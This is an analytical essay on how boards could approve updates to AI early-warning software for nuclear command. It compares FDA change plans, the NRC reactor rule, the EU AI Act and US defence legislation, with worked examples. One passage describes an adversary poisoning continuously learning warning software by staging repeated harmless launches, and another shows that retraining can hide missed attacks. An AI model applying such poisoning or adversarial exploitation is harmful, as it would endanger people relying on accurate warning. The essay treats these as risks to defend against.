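Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 treats early warning mainly as an opportunity for AI. Congress's opinion is that careful use of AI could make early warning networks more secure, according to the text reproduced in *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Congress adds that AI must not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

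The section's policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it names three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions. All three concern weapons and orders, so they could all work as intended even if faulty software convinced a president that an attack was under way and officers then carried out the president's order by hand. A lawyer could argue that "nuclear safeguards" includes reliable warning, but the section does not say so.

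International statements have the same gap, with one exception. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan, who calls the agreement nonbinding, also cites a 2022 paper in which France, Britain and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning, though the paper does not mention AI. The State Department included similar wording in a draft of its declaration on military AI, but the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons. Even the 2022 promise would not settle whether a retrained classifier may go into service, because a human can stay in control of a process while relying on a bad detector.

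Congress seems to have added little on AI in nuclear command in the next year's act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Neither the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation nor the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists a provision on the subject, though both cover only selected provisions and may have omitted a minor one. The act also contains a separate group of sections on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

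The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, finished in June 2026, goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not do so. For the systems it covers, the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene and a fail-safe return to manual control. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record included warning software, it would fill the gap in record-keeping that NORAD had before June 1980.

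The House passed its own version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The launch ban in the Senate draft would apply to the last step in the chain, whereas a launch detector works at the first.

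### Whether military review is stricter

Officers could fairly reply that they need no outside regulator, because their own review is already stricter than the FDA's. Strategic Command's boards appear to consider changes one by one, which the FDA does not do under a change plan. The military also controls the whole process, so it can run the old and new versions side by side, rehearse with the crews who will use them, and withdraw a bad version by order, while the FDA may have to go to court. Shanahan describes the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations as absolute. On this view, approving changes in advance would weaken a review that now covers every change.

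This argument is good on control but weaker on independence, because a board can examine every change and still share its commander's wish to have the update soon. NORAD's hurried software correction of June 1980 shows the danger. An absolute standard is also of little use in attack detection, because no test can show whether an update meets it.

Public evidence can show that review procedures exist and, occasionally, that they failed. To judge how strict they are, an outsider would need to know how many changes the boards have rejected, why, and how the approved ones performed. The FDA's guidance gives no comparable figures for change plans, so anyone who calls either system stricter is comparing rules rather than results. Strategic Command must keep the content of planned changes secret, but it could publish how many its boards considered and rejected each year. Congress would have good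 reason to question the boards if they had never rejected a change.

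## Which changes to warning software could still be approved in advance

A board that reviews every change individually can refuse a bad one, but it may spend weeks on a harmless one while software with a known fault stays in service. A change plan would let the board approve harmless changes in advance. To do this, the board has to judge from the description of a change whether a version that does not exist yet would be safe to release if it passed a test fixed today.

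### Five questions about a proposed change

The board could take one change at a time and answer these questions in writing, in this order:

1. Can engineers test the effect of the change on real data? The data must include the cases the change could harm as well as those it should improve.
2. Could an enemy exploit it? If so, the average result is not enough, and the plan needs a pass mark for the conditions an enemy would choose.
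3. Would operators see a failure in use? It has to show up in ordinary launches or false reports, because nobody can wait for an attack to reveal it.
4. Could they reverse the change in time? Restoring the old version usually takes minutes, but this helps only if the fault appears before it does serious harm.
5. Does it leave attack assessment unchanged? Officers should be able to draw the same conclusions from the same event as before. The engineers cannot answer this alone, because the answer depends on how officers use the software's output.

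If an enemy could exploit a change, or if its failures would be hard to see or reverse, the board may be able to solve the problem by attaching a condition. If there are no real data, or if the change alters attack assessment, the board should keep the change out of the plan and review it individually. The evidence will still be missing, but named people will have accepted the uncertainty about one particular version instead of relying on a test that could not have detected a problem.

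The table applies the questions to seven changes.

| Change | Real test data? | Exploitable? | Failure visible? | Reversible in time? | Assessment unchanged? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display fix | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the information is the same | Approve in advance |
| Recalibration of a known sensor | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve in advance, with a test of the whole chain |
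| Retraining to reject natural clutter | Plenty on false reports, little on the launches at risk | Yes | Partly | Usually | Yes | Approve in advance, with a pass mark for launches that resemble clutter |
| Adding a missile type seen in tests | If it flies often | Yes | If it flies often | Usually | Only if no launch is dismissed because of its label | Approve in advance above a minimum number of flights |
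| Moving an alarm threshold | Yes, for launches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within a tested range | Approve a range in advance |
| Changing how sensors are combined | Not on shared errors | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Review individually |
| Automatic continuous learning | No | Yes | Often too late | Not reliably | Unknown | Keep out of the live system |

### Display fixes and recalibration

Suppose a display cuts off the last digit of a missile count, so that 12 missiles appear as 1. Engineers can send a year of recorded messages to the old and corrected displays and compare every field. Each message has one correct appearance, so they don't need a panel or statistics to judge the result. They should also replay the messages from past false alarms, which contain combinations that ordinary traffic may never produce. If the engineers also changed unconfirmed reports from yellow to red, the numbers would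 still match, but officers might react sooner. The board should treat the colour as a separate change and test it with crews.

Recalibration is nearly as simple. A satellite's infrared sensor drifts with age, and engineers correct its readings by pointing it at stars of known brightness. But more accurate readings can make the system worse, because other software uses them. If the classifier ignores anything below 100 units, and the correction lowers every reading by 10 per cent, a plume that used to register as 105 now registers as 94.5 and is ignored.

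CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, describes a similar case in a hypothetical hospital. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward alarm from another company uses this estimate to set its threshold. The first program's maker recalibrates it on newer patients under a change plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward alarm may then get worse, although nobody has changed it, because it now receives scores outside the range its maker tested. A change plan for warning software should therefore require engineers to replay recorded launches through every program that receives the recalibrated data, up to the officers' displays.

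### Retraining a detector to ignore sun glare

Glare from sunlit clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so engineers have good reason to train a detector to reject it, and they have plenty of examples to train it on. But some real launches look much like glare.

Suppose the classifier relies mainly on how long a bright spot lasts. A reflection usually fades quickly, while most rocket motors burn for minutes. But some launches are visible only briefly, because cloud hides the start or the motor burns out early. The table shows an invented year of recordings, using the earlier rate of 144 launches a month.

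| How long the spot is visible | Natural flashes | Real launches |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 900 | 6 |
| 20 to 40 seconds | 90 | 14 |
| 40 to 60 seconds | 10 | 80 |
| Over 60 seconds | 0 | 1,628 |

The old version reports every spot that lasts at least 20 seconds, so it makes 100 false reports a year and detects 1,722 of 1,728 launches, or 99.7 per cent. Engineers then retrain it on thousands of extra flashes. The new version reports only spots that last at least 40 seconds, and false reports fall to 10 a year.

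A reduction from 100 to 10 is too large to attribute to chance, so on this evidence the update is clearly a success. Engineers can measure the reduction in a few days by replaying the year's recordings. They need the full year because the angle of the sun changes with the seasons.

The new version detects 1,708 launches, or 98.8 per cent, which is 0.8 percentage points lower than the old version. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for this loss is about 1.2 points, so the update would pass even a strict margin of 2 points. But all 14 of the newly missed launches were visible for less than 40 seconds. The old version detected 14 of the 20 launches in that group, and the new one detects none. Because the new version has learned to classify such launches as glare, it could miss an attack by an enemy who uses fast-burning missiles or launches under broken cloud.

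The plan therefore needs a separate pass mark for brief launches, just as it does for the missile type a detector handles worst. With 20 brief launches a year and no misses, the engineers would need about 17 months of evidence to claim a sensitivity of 90 per cent and 15 years to claim 99 per cent.

Developers can make thousands more test cases from real plumes and clouds by cutting recordings of long launches down to 30 seconds and adding them to recordings of glare. This is a much better simulation than an invented attack because it doesn't require guessing an enemy's plan. The test cases can still be wrong in two ways. A missile built to burn out quickly may have a different plume from the first 30 seconds of an ordinary one. And if glare has already driven the sensor to its maximum reading, adding a plume produces an image the satellite could never have recorded.

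A better update would use evidence that glare is unlikely to produce. A rocket climbs and turns towards its target, whereas a reflection shifts with the sun, the clouds and the satellite. Suppose a version that uses movement makes 30 false reports a year and detects 13 of the 20 brief launches. The board should prefer it to the first update because it hardly changes the detection of brief launches, even though it removes fewer false reports. But the board would also want the artificial cases, because 20 launches is a small sample. If this version and the current software disagree on three of them, the true loss in detection could be more than 20 percentage points, even though the measured loss is 5. The Soviet engineers' remedy, a check against a satellite in another orbit, also added information instead of ignoring more flashes.

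This change can go into a plan if it meets the usual pass marks and the one for brief launches, on both real and artificial recordings. The old version should then run in the background for a year. Reports that only the old version produces should go to an analyst rather than the crew, who would otherwise get all the old false alarms back. The analyst could compare these reports with radar tracks and public launch announcements, and restore the old version if the new one had missed real launches.

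### Thresholds and new missile types

An engineer can move an alarm threshold without retraining anything, and may not think of it as a software change. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the cut-off in a program for shortlisting job applicants. This changes the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

In the recordings of glare, lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 seconds detects 14 more launches a year but adds 90 false reports, about six for each additional launch. Removing the threshold detects another six launches a year but adds another 900 false reports, or 150 for each additional launch. In a ten-day crisis, the crew would then receive about 27 false reports, compared with three at the 20-second threshold.

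Engineers can measure all this in advance, and an officer can restore the old setting in seconds. The board could therefore approve a range, say from 20 to 40 seconds, after seeing both kinds of error at several settings within it. It should also name the officer who may move the threshold. It should test whether a crew can handle the false reports at the most sensitive setting, since a commander is most likely to ask for that setting in a crisis. The range should apply only to launch reports, because if the software also estimated the probability of an attack, nobody could measure how many attacks a new threshold would miss.

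Engineers can teach the classifier to name a new missile type once they have data from enough test flights. If they require 29 correct identifications without an error, which supports a claim of 90 per cent accuracy, a missile tested four times a year will take about seven years to qualify. Until then, the software should report it as a launch of unknown type, which is accurate but less useful.

The engineers must also test every older type again. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes catastrophic forgetting. If developers continue to train a model only on new cases, it adapts too strongly to them and loses what it had learned from the old ones. This is another reason to keep old recordings and mix some of them into the new training data.

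Labels can also influence attack assessment, because an officer may stop paying attention to a rocket that the software labels as a satellite launcher. The plan could allow new labels that add detail to a report, but any change that would dismiss a launch or lower its priority should go to individual review.

### Combining sensors and continuous learning

When engineers merge infrared and radar data in a new way, they can test how often the result is right on ordinary launches, but not how often both sensors will now make the same mistake, because that would require many more serious false alarms than anyone has recorded. Operators would see little sign of the problem in daily use either, since agreement between the sensors looks the same whether or not it is genuine. The change also directly affects attack assessment, because officers treat confirmation by a second kind of sensor as their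 main protection against a false alarm. No condition in a change plan solves these problems, so the board should review each such change individually, starting with why one program needs to combine the two data streams at all.

Software that keeps learning while in service is even harder to approve. The board cannot test next month's version today, and if the software changes every day, engineers may not know which earlier version to restore. An enemy could also teach it something false. If a state launched a satellite from the same site every Thursday for a year, software that learns from each harmless outcome would come to treat Thursday launches from that site as harmless. The state could then launch a warhead from there on a Thursday.

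The operator would lose little by forbidding warning software to learn while in use. The system can still collect and label recordings all the time, while engineers retrain a separate copy every few months and release it only if it passes the tests. The software in use would then lag a few months behind the latest recordings, but it would be a fixed version that someone has examined.

### What to keep from the medical plan

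Reviewing every change individually can also discourage updates. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2 per cent of AI devices authorised by the FDA reported an update with new data. Some makers may have updated without reporting it, and many devices were new, but González and colleagues also blame slow and expensive re-approval for leaving obsolete software in use. A military board that made every update difficult could leave obsolete warning software in use too.

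Five parts of the FDA template would be useful for the changes that qualify. The most basic is the list of permitted changes. Engineers can see what they may do from an entry such as "reject sun glare, without changing the radar software or any threshold", and a reviewer can notice when they have done something else.

The plan should also set the pass marks in advance. González and colleagues want makers to decide before approval how they will weigh the results if an update improves one measure and worsens another. The glare update does this, since it removes 90 false reports a year but misses 14 launches. An engineer who has spent months on it will be tempted to accept the missed launches, so the board should decide, before there are any results, how many it would accept for a given reduction in false reports.

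Sealed test data matter, especially for replays of past anomalies, because engineers could easily adjust a detector until it handles the few famous false alarms. The operator should keep some lesser-known anomalies away from the developers and use them only in the final test.

The medical practice of keeping version records transfers easily to warning software. González and colleagues recommend that a maker be able to reproduce any past output from the input and the software version. With such records, an investigator could rerun the input from the minutes before a false alarm on the version that was in use.

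Finally, a version that fails must not go into service. If a commander needs it anyway, the board can approve an exception under its own name, but nobody should lower the pass mark and record the update as a success.

### How reactor operators decide which changes need approval

Engineers at nuclear power plants also maintain safety systems that rarely have to act, such as emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets them make many changes without prior approval under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*).

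The rule has no list of permitted changes. A plant's operator may make any change that does not require an amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and does not meet any of eight criteria. Four of these cover changes that cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. The operator also needs approval if a change could

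- create an accident of a new type,
- make important equipment malfunction with a new result,
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold back radioactive material, or
- depart from the method of safety analysis described in the plant's safety report.

For every change it makes without approval, the operator must write down why none of the criteria applied. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

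A warning board could use similar criteria to check whether a change on its list has unforeseen effects. The criteria about new kinds of failure would be the most valuable, because a test that counts only known errors would miss such failures. A program that merges infrared and radar data might make every known error rarer but introduce one that separate programs could not produce, such as a false radar confirmation caused by an infrared error.

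The criterion about methods applies to new intelligence estimates. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* recounts that in 1997 NRC staff found that an operator judging a change had to analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method, rather than compare results from two different methods. Engineers who revised a set of simulated raids would likewise have to run the old and new software on the same raids, and would need approval for the revised set itself.

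Under the reactor rule, an operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so minimal increases in risk could add up. If ten changes each raised the frequency of an accident by 5 per cent, the total increase would be 63 per cent. The regular summaries give the NRC a chance to notice this, but a warning board should also compare each version with the original, as the FDA recommends.

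In July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax the rule. Operators could use calculated risks, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal, provided they also preserve safety margins and layers of protection. They could also change their methods of analysis without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking the credibility of those methods. The agency would then examine the process instead of each new model, which is close to the idea behind a change plan. It cites FDA guidance on computer models as a precedent, but wants a programme tailored to each method rather than one generic programme. The proposal is not final. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

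Calculated risks are credible for reactors because engineers have counted many of the smaller events that lead to an accident. They regularly test the emergency pumps and generators and record how often one fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and both its backup generators fail to start once in 2,000 attempts. The plant would then lose all power about once in 40,000 years. Nobody has observed a plant for that long, but operators can obtain the two rates used in the calculation from experience. The NRC notes that today's reactors have decades of operating data, while new designs often lack such data when a developer first applies for a licence and would build them up in operation.

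Engineers can also count some failures in a warning system, such as sensor outages, corrupted messages and missed launches. They have no comparable figures for how the software responds to an attack, and years of peace don't provide any. An enemy might also look for the cases the detector handles worst, whereas an earthquake doesn't seek out the least reliable pump. A warning board could therefore copy the written evaluations and the criteria for new failures, but it could not soundly approve a change to attack assessment on the grounds that the calculated risk was low.

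### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule much like a change plan. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in service, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes clear that this includes software that adapts automatically. (A 2026 amendment has changed Article 43, and the Commission's online text still has the earlier wording.)

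The EU therefore offers its clearest exemption for the kind of change that a warning operator should forbid. The exemption is reasonable for a product whose provider soon learns from its mistakes. CERRE points out that the Act also gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment, because a broader scope means fewer assessments later. A military contractor would have the same incentive, so a warning board should reject an entry as vague as "improve robustness to new conditions".

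None of this would bind a European state's warning system, because the AI Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the division of powers under the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy. The legislators took no position on whether advance approval would work in military systems. Civil experience will not settle that question soon, because CERRE expects the duties for high-risk systems to apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

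### Proposals for governing AI in nuclear command

Most official commitments on AI in nuclear command concern human control of the decision to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in a national security journal, lists the same principle first among its five. A report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) grew out of discussions among advisers who worried that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

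The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends stricter oversight where the stakes are higher. It ranks software that models the ageing of warheads near the low end, and early warning and decision support much higher. Its proposed risk assessment would cover false content that generative AI presents with confidence, excessive trust by operators, and security against attacks such as poisoned training data. The last two apply directly to a launch classifier, while the first matters mainly if someone adds a language model, for example to summarise sensor reports for a commander. The memo also recommends that the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA, its advanced research agency, join the Nuclear Weapons Council.

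This framework would help officials decide whether to introduce an AI system. It is less clear how it would handle repeated retraining of a system they had already accepted. Officials could use the five questions to screen each retrained version and reserve the full assessment for changes that fail them.

Saltini and Pan (2024) go further in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* and argue for a numerical limit. They want nuclear-armed states to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and to turn this into measurable goals, such as less than one accidental launch per 10 million years. They again follow the NRC, which by 1986 had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They prefer such goals to fixed rules because states will use AI in different ways, and because rules written for current software may not prevent future failures.

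To check a system against the goal, Saltini and Pan propose event trees, which follow an initial error through each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose software produces false data about an attack once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct the data 1 time in 100, operators fail to notice 1 time in 100, and leaders order a launch in 1 of the 1,000 cases that reach them. If these chances are independent, the yearly risk is

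0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100 million

This is well within the goal. But if tired operators under pressure miss the error 1 time in 5, the risk rises to 1 in 5 million, twice the limit. With these figures, operators would face an uncorrected error only about once in 1,000 years. Showing from real events that they miss no more than 1 in 100 would require 299 cases in which they caught the error, which would take about 299,000 years. Exercises could supply cases much faster, though crews may be more alert when they expect a test.

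Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods assess human and organisational failures poorly, and that the NRC therefore still requires layers of protection. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

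Their example goal is also inadequate for warning software because it covers only accidental launches. Retraining the classifier to ignore every flash shorter than 40 seconds would count as an improvement because it removes 90 false reports a year, but the calculation would leave out the launches the classifier missed. States would need a second goal for missed launches and would have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

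Who makes that decision also matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists have taken over setting risk limits because legislatures and the public have not yet agreed on any. A limit of 1 in 10 million is a judgement about how much danger people, including those in other countries, should have to accept, even though it may look like an engineering result.

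Event trees would still be useful without an agreed limit. For each change, engineers could draw the path from a software error to the commander and mark whether each figure comes from counted events, exercises or guesses. The board could then approve a change in advance with some confidence if it affects only counted figures, as a display fix does. A new way of combining sensors affects a guessed figure, but the board would at least know which guess it was accepting.
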